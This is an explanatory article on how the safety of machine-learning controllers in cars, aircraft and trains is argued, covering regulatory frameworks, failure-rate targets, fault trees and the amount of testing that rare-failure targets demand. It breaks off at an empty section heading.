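# Safety assurance of machine-learning controllers in cars, aircraft and trains: how reliability is argued when failures are rare

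## Learned controllers and what has to be shown about them

A learned controller is a trained component whose output determines how a vehicle moves. It may be a neural network that sets a car's steering angle, or one that only locates the runway in a camera image and passes the position to an ordinary autopilot. A neural network is a long sequence of multiplications and additions. Training adjusts its coefficients, called weights, until the outputs fit a set of examples or score well in trials. Learned controllers now drive taxis with nobody at the wheel in American and Chinese cities and in Dubai, and have flown experimental aircraft.

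Safety assurance means justifying the claim that a vehicle's risks are acceptable. Much of its long tradition in aviation, rail and car-making assumes that the designer can explain every part of the design. Nobody wrote down the rule a learned controller uses to turn a camera image into a steering angle, so nobody can explain it in the usual way. Testing does not easily make up for the missing explanation, because the failures that matter are so rare. A hypothetical driverless car, the motorway example, travels at 100 km/h and may cause at most one fatal crash in 10 million hours, or a billion kilometres. One such car would have to drive day and night for about 1,140 years to cover that distance once.

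### The control loop and where training enters it

Every automatic vehicle runs a loop many times a second. Sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar (ranging by laser) take measurements. Software uses these to estimate where the vehicle is, how fast it is moving and what surrounds it, then chooses a manoeuvre. Actuators operate the brakes, the steering, the motors or a wing's control surfaces. The vehicle's movement then changes what the sensors measure next.

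Errors can compound in a closed loop because each output affects later inputs. A slightly wrong steering output moves the car to one side of its lane, where the camera image looks a little less like the training examples, and the next output may be worse. A network that sorts photographs does not have this problem because its outputs do not affect its later inputs. Good accuracy on recorded images is therefore weak evidence of how well a network will steer a car.

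Machine learning is most often used in the control loop for perception. A neural network turns images into positions of obstacles, lane edges or a runway, and conventional code uses those positions to control the vehicle. Airbus tested this kind of arrangement in 2020, when an A350 airliner taxied, took off and landed using image recognition, with test pilots on board. Engineers like this division because they can check the network's output, such as the distance to the runway, against independent measurements. But the conventional code does not, on its own, protect against the network's errors. If the network misses a pedestrian in the car's path, the code will steer the car into the pedestrian. This is a dangerous failure, meaning an output that leads to harm if nothing corrects it, even though no hardware has broken and the code has no errors.

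In other vehicles the network produces the manoeuvre itself, and engineers call it a policy. They can train it by imitation, adjusting the weights until the outputs match recordings of human drivers or pilots. Tesla uses such a network, trained on video of human driving, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. Engineers can also use reinforcement learning, in which the network controls a simulated vehicle and the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise a score that rewards progress and penalises collisions. Recordings of ordinary driving contain few emergencies to imitate. For reinforcement learning, engineers can simulate as many emergencies as they like, but these are only as realistic as the simulator. With either method, there may be no intermediate quantity to check, such as the distance to the runway.

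ACAS X is a family of systems that warn of other aircraft and advise a manoeuvre to avoid collision. Engineers wrote a probabilistic model of how two aircraft may move and, working backwards from collisions, computed a score for each possible advisory in each situation. For ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, the resulting table took more than two gigabytes, too much for typical avionics, so researchers at Stanford trained small networks to reproduce it in a few megabytes. Engineers therefore have a reference answer for every entry in the table, which nobody has for driving. However, the networks interpolate between entries, and agreement at the entries does not guarantee good advice between them.

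### Frozen networks and networks that go on learning

In 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a first plan for assuring such systems, the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. It separates "learned AI", which developers train beforehand and which stays the same in operation, from "learning AI", which keeps changing in service.

A frozen network does not change in service, so engineers assess the same version that flies. A manufacturer may collect data in service, retrain the network and install a new version, but each version has to go through safety assurance again, which the FAA notes limits how often updates can come. If a network changes in service, there is no fixed version to assess. Its developers would have to show that the learning procedure itself is safe, whatever the vehicle encounters, and the FAA leaves that to research.

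Freezing the weights does not fully determine the outputs. In slides on the same plan, the FAA (2024) described learned AI as producing deterministic algorithms, but Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) note in *ML meets aerospace* that graphics processors can return different results for identical inputs because they work in parallel. They also count it as non-determinism when imperceptible noise in an image changes the output. Strictly, this is sensitivity, since the input did change, but the practical effect is much the same, because two approaches to the same runway that look alike to a pilot may give different results.

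### Why conventional software assurance does not transfer

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, illustrates conventional assurance. Engineers turn what the system must do into high-level requirements for the software, then into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write code from. Every piece of code traces back to a requirement, and every requirement has a test. The engineers then measure which statements and decisions in the code the tests have exercised. Code that no test has reached is a sign of a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for. How much of this a developer must do depends on the assurance level, which reflects how severe a failure would be. According to Luettig and colleagues, assuring the high-level requirements may be enough at aviation's level D, but from level C upwards assurance has to cover all the requirements.

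Suppose a neural network is required to recognise a runway. No low-level requirement specifies what a particular weight should be, and no engineer could derive one. The FAA says the chain of requirements breaks at this point, because the trained network is itself the lowest level of requirements. Luettig and colleagues instead place the training data at that level, as a kind of indirect specification, but still find a gap between what developers specify and how the network behaves.

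Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. The same few lines of code carry out the multiplications for every image, so a single test can exercise nearly all of them, but the network's behaviour depends on the numbers being multiplied. Researchers have tried counting activated neurons instead of executed lines, but Luettig and colleagues report that this does not cover behaviour in the way that line coverage does for conventional software. Failure analysis, in which an engineer lists the ways each part can fail and traces the effects upwards, is also difficult because, as the FAA concedes, a network's anomalous behaviour may not be identifiable.

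Conventional methods still apply to the chip and to the code that executes the weights. They can show that the aircraft runs exactly the network that the developers trained, but not whether that network works well.

Even small networks can be hard to assure. Luettig and colleagues studied one that identifies which light-emitting diode has been connected to an aircraft's lighting system from the way voltage varies with current. When they wrote out the safety argument for emergency lighting, they could not show that their list of operating conditions was complete, had no measure of how much test data was enough, and could not be sure they had covered every source of unintended behaviour. These problems are unlikely to be easier to solve for a network that interprets camera images of a motorway at dusk.

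Aviation already accepts functions that work only most of the time. For one use of satellite navigation, the rules require a stated accuracy at 95 per cent probability, so probabilistic performance does not by itself rule out approval. But engineers understand much of where satellite navigation errors come from (the geometry of the satellites, the equipment) and can model them, while they have nothing comparable for the errors of a trained network.

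### How a fixed program can have a failure rate

A neural network whose weights are fixed does not wear out, and it gives nearly the same output each time it receives the same input. It may therefore seem odd to assign it a failure rate, as one would a pump or a brake valve.

The randomness is in the inputs. Consider all the situations in which the network's output would be dangerous. That set is fixed on the day the developers freeze the weights. Nobody can predict when the vehicle will run into one of its members. If situations that call on the network arise *r* times per hour, and a fraction *p* of them belongs to the dangerous set, then the expected number of dangerous failures per hour is

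λ = *r* × *p*.

Here λ is the failure rate per hour and *p* is the failure rate per demand, the more natural measure for a function that a vehicle uses only occasionally. Calculating *p* requires weighting each situation by how often it occurs in the operating domain, meaning the stated roads or routes, speeds, weather and traffic in which the system is approved to operate.

Suppose the car in the motorway example encounters a stationary obstacle once every 100 hours. If every failure to respond caused a fatal crash, and the car faced no other hazard, the target of one fatal crash in 10 million hours would allow one failure in 100,000 encounters. Luettig and colleagues discuss a hypothetical requirement that a network recognise an object with 98 per cent probability, and ask what happens in the other 2 per cent of cases. If the car failed to respond in 2 per cent of its encounters, it would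 have a fatal crash every 5,000 hours, 2,000 times as often as the target allows.

This slightly understates the network's reliability, because the network gets many images of the same obstacle as the car approaches and may recognise in one image what it missed in the last. But successive images are not independent trials. If the network fails to recognise an overturned white lorry in one image, it will probably fail again a tenth of a second later, so it is safer to count situations than images.

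The formula also shows that a failure rate depends on the operating domain as well as the network. If the number of obstacles on the road doubles, the failure rate doubles, even though the network's weights are unchanged. Luettig and colleagues make a similar point about drift: a model developed without mistakes can begin to fail because its surroundings have moved away from the training data. They compare this to hardware failure, as a random process in time, except that ageing is not the only cause. They regard it as an open research question how to calculate a reliability figure for such a model that could be used in an aircraft's safety assessment.

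Cars with the same weights will also tend to make the same error in the same situation, where human drivers might well make different choices. This may or may not explain an incident on 5 November 2026, when three driverless cars operated by Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, drove into a construction zone on a Californian freeway (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

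### What speed changes

The faster a vehicle travels, the less time there is to notice an error and respond to it. A vehicle that brakes evenly from speed *v* at deceleration *a* stops in a time *v*/*a* and a distance *v*²/2*a*. A car at 120 km/h that brakes at 6 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road, needs about 93 metres and 5.6 seconds. At 100 km/h, the speed in the motorway example, it needs 64 metres. A half-second delay before braking at 120 km/h adds 17 metres, so the learned controller has to recognise an obstacle from at least about 110 metres away.

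A high-speed train at 300 km/h that brakes at 1 m/s² takes about 3.5 kilometres and 83 seconds to stop. No camera on the front of the train can be relied on to find an obstacle at that distance, let alone around a bend, and better training will not change this. High-speed railways therefore depend on fences and on signalling that keeps other trains out of the stretch ahead. A learned controller that monitors the track cannot replace the signalling, though it can reduce the force of a collision or help at low speed.

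A car whose controller has failed can usually brake to a halt within seconds, although a stationary car in a motorway lane is also a hazard. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so whatever takes over from its failed controller has to be able to fly it. Two airliners approaching head-on, each at 250 m/s, close a 15-kilometre gap in 30 seconds, and both still have to fly on and land after the danger has passed.

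### Where learned controllers are in use

Cars are far ahead of aircraft and trains in using learned controllers, most widely for driver assistance, where the car steers and brakes but a human must supervise. By July 2026, 70.5 per cent of new passenger cars in China had such functions, according to a Chinese ministry official quoted in Global Times' *Chinese companies make new progress in driverless taxi development*. These systems generally depend on trained perception, with the driver as the safeguard.

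Robotaxis operate without that safeguard. Waymo gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 American metropolitan areas, according to company figures in UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*. Data from California's public utilities regulator show 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, which gives some support to that scale (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In China, Pony.ai and Toyota have begun a fully driverless commercial service in Guangzhou with a new model, according to RTTNews' *Pony AI, Toyota Launch BZ4X Robotaxi In Guangzhou* (2026). Baidu's Apollo Go, the largest Chinese operator, opened its driverless cars to Uber customers in Dubai in August (Leggett, 2026, *Uber launches Baidu’s fully driverless Apollo Go in Dubai*). Apollo Go was only beginning road tests in London in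 July, according to TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026).

Most of this is city driving, and the record at motorway speed is much shorter. Waymo started driverless freeway rides in California in November 2025, paused them in May 2026 after trouble with construction sites, and resumed them in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 11 November 2026 California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo also suspended freeway rides in all its other markets, while city rides continued. A service close to the motorway example has therefore existed for about a year, with interruptions, and was not running in late November 2026.

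Learned controllers in aircraft are still experimental. The best-known test aircraft is the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter. The US defence research agency DARPA and the US Air Force announced in 2024 that trained policies had flown it in mock combat against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots on board who could take over. Luettig and colleagues wrote in 2024 that commercial aircraft contained no AI components, not even for entertainment, although the FAA had cited ACAS X as a product of machine learning a few months before. The disagreement is probably about definitions, since the ACAS X table is calculated from a model rather than fitted to data. *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024) reported that Europe's aviation regulator expected pilot assistance this decade and fully autonomous airliners around 2050, while the FAA gave no dates. *Safety Assurance for Artificial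 Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still found uncertainty about how to certify learned flight control and collision avoidance.

Driverless metros have carried passengers for decades, but they run on conventional, fixed logic on closed lines and contain no learned controller in the sense used here. Machine learning is used when a driverless train runs on an open line, with level crossings, animals and people, and must detect the obstacles a driver would otherwise watch for. From 2022, the German project safe.trAIn, led by Siemens, studied how one might assure learned obstacle detection for driverless regional trains.

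Magnetic-levitation trains in passenger service also use conventional control. Researchers have tried using neural networks and reinforcement learning to control the levitation, mostly in simulation and on laboratory rigs. Some of these trains hang from the track by magnetic attraction, which grows stronger as the gap closes. Without constant correction, the magnet either drops away from the rail or clamps onto it. The gap is about a centimetre, and if the controller fails, another system has only a fraction of a second to take over.

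## Set the operating domain and the safety target

Engineers describe the operating domain first because the failure rate depends on it. Then they list what could go wrong in it, rate how bad each outcome would be and decide how often it may happen. Finally, they divide each permitted rate among the vehicle's components, which gives the learned controller its own target.

### Describing the operating domain

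The invented car in the motorway example may drive on motorways with a central barrier, at up to 100 km/h, by day or night, in rain but not in snow or ice, as long as it can see at least 150 metres ahead. It may not enter roadworks. Each restriction removes some hazards, such as oncoming traffic, but also creates a boundary that the car must stay within.

Under the framework in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), developers first describe who will use the system and for what, in step-by-step scenarios that include some outside its intended conditions. They then tabulate the operating conditions of the whole system, identify the functions that a network will perform, and derive a more detailed domain for the network itself. This domain includes distributions as well as ranges, because the failure rate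 depends on how often each condition occurs. For example, a range can include night driving without specifying whether a car does it for 5 or 50 per cent of its hours.

Carmakers call the vehicle's operating domain its operational design domain, or ODD. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, calls it the operational domain and uses "ODD" only for the operating conditions of the trained component.

### Missing conditions and unnoticed exits

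A domain description can omit a condition that matters. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) examines a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. Small networks estimate the aircraft's sideways offset and heading from camera images. The images came from a flight simulator and showed a single runway. A network trained only on morning images had a mean squared error of 2.3 on other morning images and 103 on night images. If the domain description had not mentioned the time of day, developers could have tested that network on thousands of morning images without discovering its poor performance at night. A network trained on all conditions had a lower error at night, 15.7, but this was still four to six times its error at other times.

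When defining the operating domain, engineers are more likely to overlook combinations of conditions than a single condition such as night. For example, they may miss low sun on a wet road if the network has passed separate tests in low sun and on wet roads. Ten conditions with three possible values each give 59,049 combinations.

The vehicle may also leave its domain without detecting it. Limits on speed and location are easy to check because the car measures its speed and can find its position on a map. EASA expects the check to be much harder when the input is an image. No set of pixel values marks the point where rain becomes too heavy, and the network will usually keep producing outputs that look like reliable ones. Roadworks, which caused Waymo's trouble on freeways, can appear overnight on a stretch that the map still shows as clear.

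A vehicle that detects it has left its operating domain must still respond safely. In the design by Paul and colleagues, a filter rejects images unlike the training data, and the network then produces no output. During a landing, this loss of guidance can be as catastrophic as wrong guidance. EASA expects alerts and procedures to keep operation safe once a system has left its domain, but a driverless car has no driver to alert. The car has to find a safe place to stop while in conditions it was not designed for.

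### Listing hazards and rating their severity

Aviation engineers identify hazards through functional hazard assessment. For each function of the aircraft, they ask what would happen in each phase of flight if it stopped or went wrong without anyone noticing. The FAA's guidance on systems in large aeroplanes, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), calls for this early in the design because the answers determine how much redundancy and rigour each function needs.

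One entry in the assessment by Paul and colleagues is incorrect lateral steering during landing, which prevents the aircraft from landing safely and is rated catastrophic. In cruise, this function would not be used. The assessment also includes two failure conditions specific to the network: wrong outputs caused by ordinary disturbances, such as a slightly tilted image, and inputs unlike the training data. Paul and colleagues offer these as examples and do not claim the list is complete.

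In the motorway example, one function is to brake for an obstacle in the lane. If the function is lost, the car hits the obstacle. If it malfunctions, the car may brake hard for an obstacle that does not exist, with a lorry 30 metres behind. A network adjusted to miss fewer obstacles will usually raise more false alarms. Developers therefore need separate targets for missed obstacles and false alarms, or they may reduce one by increasing the other.

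The FAA sets the permitted frequency of each failure condition according to its severity. The assurance level follows the same scale.

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significantly reduced safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
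| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |

These figures are orders of magnitude, and for the two worst classes the FAA may accept a result up to three times higher. If a failure matters only in one phase, such as landing, the limit applies to each flight, because averaging over hours of cruising would understate the risk.

In addition, no single failure, however improbable, may cause a catastrophic condition. The FAA counts several failures as one if engineers cannot show that they are independent. Failures in three copies of the same network might therefore count as a single failure, even if each copy has its own camera.

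The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. That gave a limit of one in 10 million hours for all such causes. Checking the total risk from all hazards was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, which is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service, but it does not regard the figure as an accident-rate goal.

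European railways use similar numbers. Under the European Union's common safety method, a technical failure that could directly cause an accident with many deaths may occur at most once in a billion operating hours. The limit is once in 10 million hours if the accident would affect very few people but could kill at least one. Rail engineers call the permitted frequency of a hazard its tolerable hazard rate, and use it to choose a safety integrity level (SIL) for the function that protects against it. SIL 4, the highest, covers rates from 10⁻⁹ up to 10⁻⁸ per hour, and each lower level covers rates ten times higher than the level above. Engineers may instead show that a new system is as safe as a comparable one already in use. Learned obstacle detection would presumably be compared with a train driver.

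Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems, engineers rate each hazard for severity, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter) and controllability (how likely people are to avoid the harm). The combined ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, or no level for small risks. Only the worst rating on all three scales gives ASIL D, and one step down on any one scale gives C. The standard sets no permitted frequency of harm, but it does set a target frequency for random hardware failures, which is below 10⁻⁸ per hour at ASIL D.

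Unwanted steering at 100 km/h is an ASIL D hazard in a driverless car. In an ordinary car, a hazard may get a lower ASIL because most drivers could brake or steer out of trouble. Without a driver, most hazards move to the worst controllability rating, so the same component may need a higher ASIL. The exposure scale still allows a lower ASIL for rare situations. Aviation is stricter about rare conditions. If an aeroplane is designed to land in very low visibility, the FAA says engineers should usually assume that it will meet such conditions.

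### Why software has a level but no failure probability

The probabilities in these schemes work best for parts that break at random. A failure in conventional software comes from a design error, and Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* says there is no agreed way to calculate how often design errors cause failures. In a mailing-list post, *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, Ellims (2015) recalls senior FAA certification staff telling him that 10⁻⁹ applied only to hardware. This is second-hand, but it fits the FAA's guidance, which reserves its probabilities for "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard. For complex functions that cannot be exhaustively tested, manufacturers rely on development assurance instead.

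An airliner's fault tree can include failure rates for pumps and processors but not for software. Engineers develop Level A software with the greatest rigour, but meeting Level A does not demonstrate that the software fails less than once in a billion hours.

Relying on an assurance level is a reasonable compromise for conventional software, because engineers can correct the errors they find. It works badly for a neural network, which developers expect to make some errors even when they have followed every development step. The assurance level does not provide the network's error rate, and a fault tree without that rate may omit the largest risk.

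In its concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks applicants to derive a conservative probability for each of the trained component's failure modes from its measured performance when a safety assessment requires numbers. It also asks them to add a margin for the difference between the component's performance on the development data and on new data. In a footnote, EASA acknowledges that connecting machine-learning probabilities with safety analysis is "challenging" and needs further research. It also notes that the errors used in these estimates are averages, which can hide poor performance in some conditions, as the night images show.

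EASA will initially accept no trained component containing items at level A or B, so a network's failure on its own should not be able to cause a hazardous or catastrophic condition. The runway system would not qualify, because Paul and colleagues assumed level A for research purposes. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, these also limit how critical such systems may be at first and do not allow safety-related ones to learn in service.

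### Harm without any fault

In May 2016 a Tesla using the Autopilot driver-assistance system drove under a white lorry trailer crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer against the bright sky. The American road safety regulator investigated and found no defect. The system was not capable enough for that situation, but it had not malfunctioned, so the case falls outside ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions.

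The car industry added ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", to cover this kind of harm. It was published as a provisional specification in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022. Engineers look for weaknesses in the system's specification or performance, and for triggering conditions that turn a weakness into a hazard, such as a white trailer against a bright sky. They also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road. Once they know a scenario is hazardous, they can improve the system or exclude the scenario from the operating domain. They cannot do this for hazardous scenarios they have not yet found, so they search for more and argue that few remain.

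Most of a learned controller's dangerous failures fall under ISO 21448 because they involve no malfunction. The standard requires manufacturers to choose a criterion for acceptable remaining risk but does not set a numerical value.

### Which driver to compare with

The simplest benchmark is the average human driver, but the average death rate depends on the roads. The American regulator estimated 1.20 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024, or about 7.5 per billion kilometres. Great Britain had 1,624 road deaths in 2023 on about 334 billion vehicle miles, or about three per billion kilometres. Its motorways carried about a fifth of the traffic but had about 6 per cent of the deaths, or roughly 0.9 per billion kilometres. A company that compared its motorway car with the average for all British roads could claim to match human drivers even if the car had three times the death rate of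 ordinary motorway driving.

The target in the motorway example, one fatal crash per billion kilometres, is therefore close to the average for British motorways, although the measures differ slightly because some fatal crashes kill more than one person. The European Commission's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles give an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, which equals one death per billion kilometres at 100 km/h. So the target is not unusually demanding.

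The average death rate includes crashes by drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so some regulators compare automated vehicles with a careful and competent driver instead. Nobody publishes a death rate for that driver, so the target depends on how many crashes one attributes to carelessness. If careful driving would prevent half of the deaths on British motorways, the benchmark would fall to about 0.45 deaths per billion kilometres, and the motorway car's target would have to be roughly halved.

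Regulators can also define the careful driver by behaviour. Guidance in the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping describes a model driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g. When another car cuts in, the automated system must avoid any collision that this driver would avoid. Engineers can test a system against this model, but such a test does not measure how often these situations arise, so it cannot replace a target rate.

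The benchmark of fewer casualties overall compares total casualties with and without automated vehicles on the roads. Suppose a fleet drives a billion kilometres a year and causes 0.8 deaths, where British motorway drivers would cause 0.9 over the same distance. If only half of those kilometres replace human driving, and the rest are new trips or empty cars repositioning, the human drivers would have caused only 0.45 deaths. The fleet therefore adds 0.35 deaths a year, even though it is safer per kilometre. Conversely, a fleet that mainly replaced drunk drivers could save lives even if it were less safe than a careful driver.

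Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and will make roads safer than they would otherwise be.

All of these comparisons can hide new harms to particular groups. Suppose that human drivers on a motorway cause 0.9 deaths per billion kilometres, 0.8 among people in vehicles and 0.1 among people on foot, such as road workers and stranded motorists. An automated car halves deaths in vehicles to 0.4 but triples deaths on foot to 0.3. Total deaths fall by more than a fifth, while road workers face three times the risk. One can argue for allowing the car because refusing it would lead to more deaths, but the people on foot get little of the benefit and did not agree to the exchange, and the manufacturer may be able to fix the problem. A separate limit for each exposed group would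 reveal the added risk even when total deaths fall, though checking these limits takes more driving because the events are rarer.

### Allocating the target with a fault tree

The motorway car's target of 10⁻⁷ fatal crashes per hour covers everything it does. To find out what this requires of the learned controller, engineers draw a fault tree, which starts with the unwanted event and branches into its possible causes. If any one cause is enough, they add the rates. If several things must happen together, they multiply, taking care that a probability already allows for the other events. The first level of the invented tree is a sum:

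| Cause of a fatal crash | Permitted rate per hour |
|---|---|
| Car does not respond to a stationary obstacle | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Car responds wrongly to moving traffic, including false braking | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Car leaves its operating domain and does not stop safely | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Brakes, steering, power or computers break down | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Hazards that nobody listed | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Total | 10 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁷ |

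Engineers set the shares by judgement and can move part of the allowance to whichever function proves hardest to build. The last share is only a reserve, because nobody can calculate the rate of hazards they have not thought of.

The car encounters a stationary obstacle once in 100 hours. For such an encounter to end in a fatal crash, the learned controller has to miss the obstacle, and the runtime monitor, a separate function that checks the controller, has to miss the error. If every such crash is fatal, the requirement is

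10⁻² × *p* × *q* ≤ 4 × 10⁻⁸,

where *p* is the probability that the learned controller misses the obstacle and *q* is the probability that the monitor then fails to catch the error. Dividing both sides by 10⁻² gives *p* × *q* ≤ 4 × 10⁻⁶. Without a monitor, *q* is 1 and the controller may miss only one obstacle in 250,000. This is stricter than the one in 100,000 that would be allowed if stationary obstacles were the only hazard.

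A monitor that catches 99 per cent of the controller's errors relaxes the controller's requirement to one miss in 2,500 encounters. But engineers have to measure the monitor's catch rate in cases where the controller has already failed. If glare impairs both systems and the monitor catches only half of the errors, the controller may miss only one obstacle in 125,000, a requirement 50 times as strict. Engineers might be able to demonstrate one miss in 2,500 with repeated trials on a test track, but they would first need evidence that the monitor still works when the controller fails.

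## Calculate how much testing the target demands

The most direct way to show that the car in the motorway example meets its target is to drive it and count the fatal crashes. The target determines how much driving this takes.

### Driving without a failure

Suppose a vehicle's failure rate is λ per hour and does not change. The probability that it operates for *T* hours without a failure is

e^(−λ*T*).

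For the motorway car, λ may be at most 10⁻⁷ per hour. A car at this limit has a 90 per cent chance of driving a million hours without a fatal crash. A car three times as dangerous still has a 74 per cent chance, so a million hours without a fatal crash is weak evidence that a car meets the target.

A car with a fatal-crash rate of exactly 10⁻⁷ per hour has a 5 per cent chance of driving 30 million hours without a fatal crash, and a car with a higher rate has a smaller chance. If a car drives that long without a fatal crash, engineers claim 95 per cent confidence that its rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour. For any other target rate λ, the chance of no fatal crash in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *T* = ln 20/λ, or about 3/λ. For 99 per cent confidence, *T* is about 4.6/λ.

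| Target rate per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time for 1,000 vehicles running without pause |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ (motorway example) | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic failure in aviation) | 3 billion | 340 years |

"95 per cent confidence" means that a car that is not safe enough has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. It does not mean that a car that passes has a 95 per cent probability of being safe enough. If nearly all the cars that companies submitted were too dangerous, most of those that passed could also be too dangerous.

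A car that meets the safety target can still fail the test. A car exactly at the limit has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 30 million hours without a fatal crash, and a car ten times safer has a 74 per cent chance. A manufacturer that wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore has to build a car far safer than the target requires.

The demonstration can still succeed after one fatal crash, but it must run longer. The probability of at most one failure in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*)(1 + λ*T*), which falls to 5 per cent when λ*T* is about 4.7. The motorway fleet would need 47 million hours instead of 30 million, or 5.4 years instead of 3.4. With two crashes it would need 63 million hours. The testers should choose the length and the permitted number of crashes before the test starts. If they plan for 30 million hours and extend the test to 47 million only if a crash happens, a car whose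 true crash rate is exactly at the limit has a 7.6 per cent chance of passing overall, instead of 5 per cent.

### Mileage estimates for cars

Kalra and Paddock did this calculation in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation. Their benchmark was the average American death rate in 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. The motorway car has to go nearly seven times as far, because its target is one fatal crash per billion kilometres and the American average was close to seven deaths over that distance.

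The 275 million miles would only show that the rate was below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the rate itself to within 20 per cent would require observing about 96 deaths. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would have to drive even further, because deaths would be rarer.

Injuries and minor crashes are much more common than deaths. Americans reported 77 injuries and 190 crashes per 100 million miles, so a few million failure-free miles would be enough to compare a fleet with either figure. But using injuries as a substitute for deaths assumes that a learned controller has the same ratio of injuries to deaths as human drivers. A controller that never follows too closely, but very rarely fails to brake at all for a stationary lorry, could injure fewer people than human drivers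 do and kill more.

Kalra and Paddock asked whether test driving could demonstrate safety before the public used the cars. Fleets in service gather miles much faster. If Waymo's 500,000 paid rides a week average five miles each (an assumption made only for the arithmetic), the company covers 275 million miles in about two years. A large commercial fleet can therefore cover a distance that was impractical for a test fleet, but by then passengers and other road users have been exposed to the risk. The miles can also be counted together only if the software stays the same.

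### Why aviation's targets are out of reach

Testing an airliner's software to its required failure rate would take too long even with a commercial fleet. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing could show that flight software meets the failure rates it needs. They worked at NASA and were writing about conventional software, but their main argument does not depend on how the program was made.

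The randomness in their model comes from the inputs, as it does for a network whose weights are fixed. They assume a constant probability of failure for each input, since a changing probability would take even more testing to measure. If the program receives *K* inputs an hour and fails on each with probability *p*, its chance of failing within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*Ktp*), the same exponential as before. A maximum failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight then corresponds to a mean time to failure of 10 billion hours. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

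Testing can be sped up when a system receives few inputs, because the idle time between them can be skipped. A system that needs an answer only once a month, with each test taking a tenth of a second, could be tested to this level in 16 days. A flight-control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so there is no idle time to skip. Having separate teams write several versions of the program does not reduce the testing either, because showing that the versions do not fail together takes as much testing as showing that one program is extremely reliable.

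Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either relax the reliability requirement or give up measuring whether software meets it. Aviation has mostly given up the measurement and uses software assurance levels instead. Butler and Finelli acknowledged that someone might find a way to calculate a system's failure probability entirely from quantities that moderate testing can measure, but they saw no sign of one.

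Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London reached a similar conclusion the same year by a different method. As Littlewood summarises it in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (2000), if a system has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and there is no other reason to expect it to be reliable, one can claim only an even chance that it will run for another *t*₀ hours without failing. If all values of λ are equally plausible at the start, the probability of surviving a further *t* hours after *t*₀ failure-free hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), which is one half when *t* equals *t*₀. On this basis, a motorway fleet that had driven for 3.4 years without a fatal crash would have an even chance of driving another 3.4 years without one.

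Claiming more than this requires some other reason to expect reliability, and Littlewood finds the usual ones too weak. Good development practice is necessary, but there is little data on how reliable its products are, and an average over past projects would still leave the next one uncertain. A mathematical proof can contain mistakes or show that a program meets the wrong specification. Littlewood notes that engineers may still achieve higher reliability than anyone can demonstrate before service. Recent airliners had met the claims made for them in advance, although the Ariane 5 rocket, built by engineers who were no less competent, had not.

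### Fixing failures as they appear

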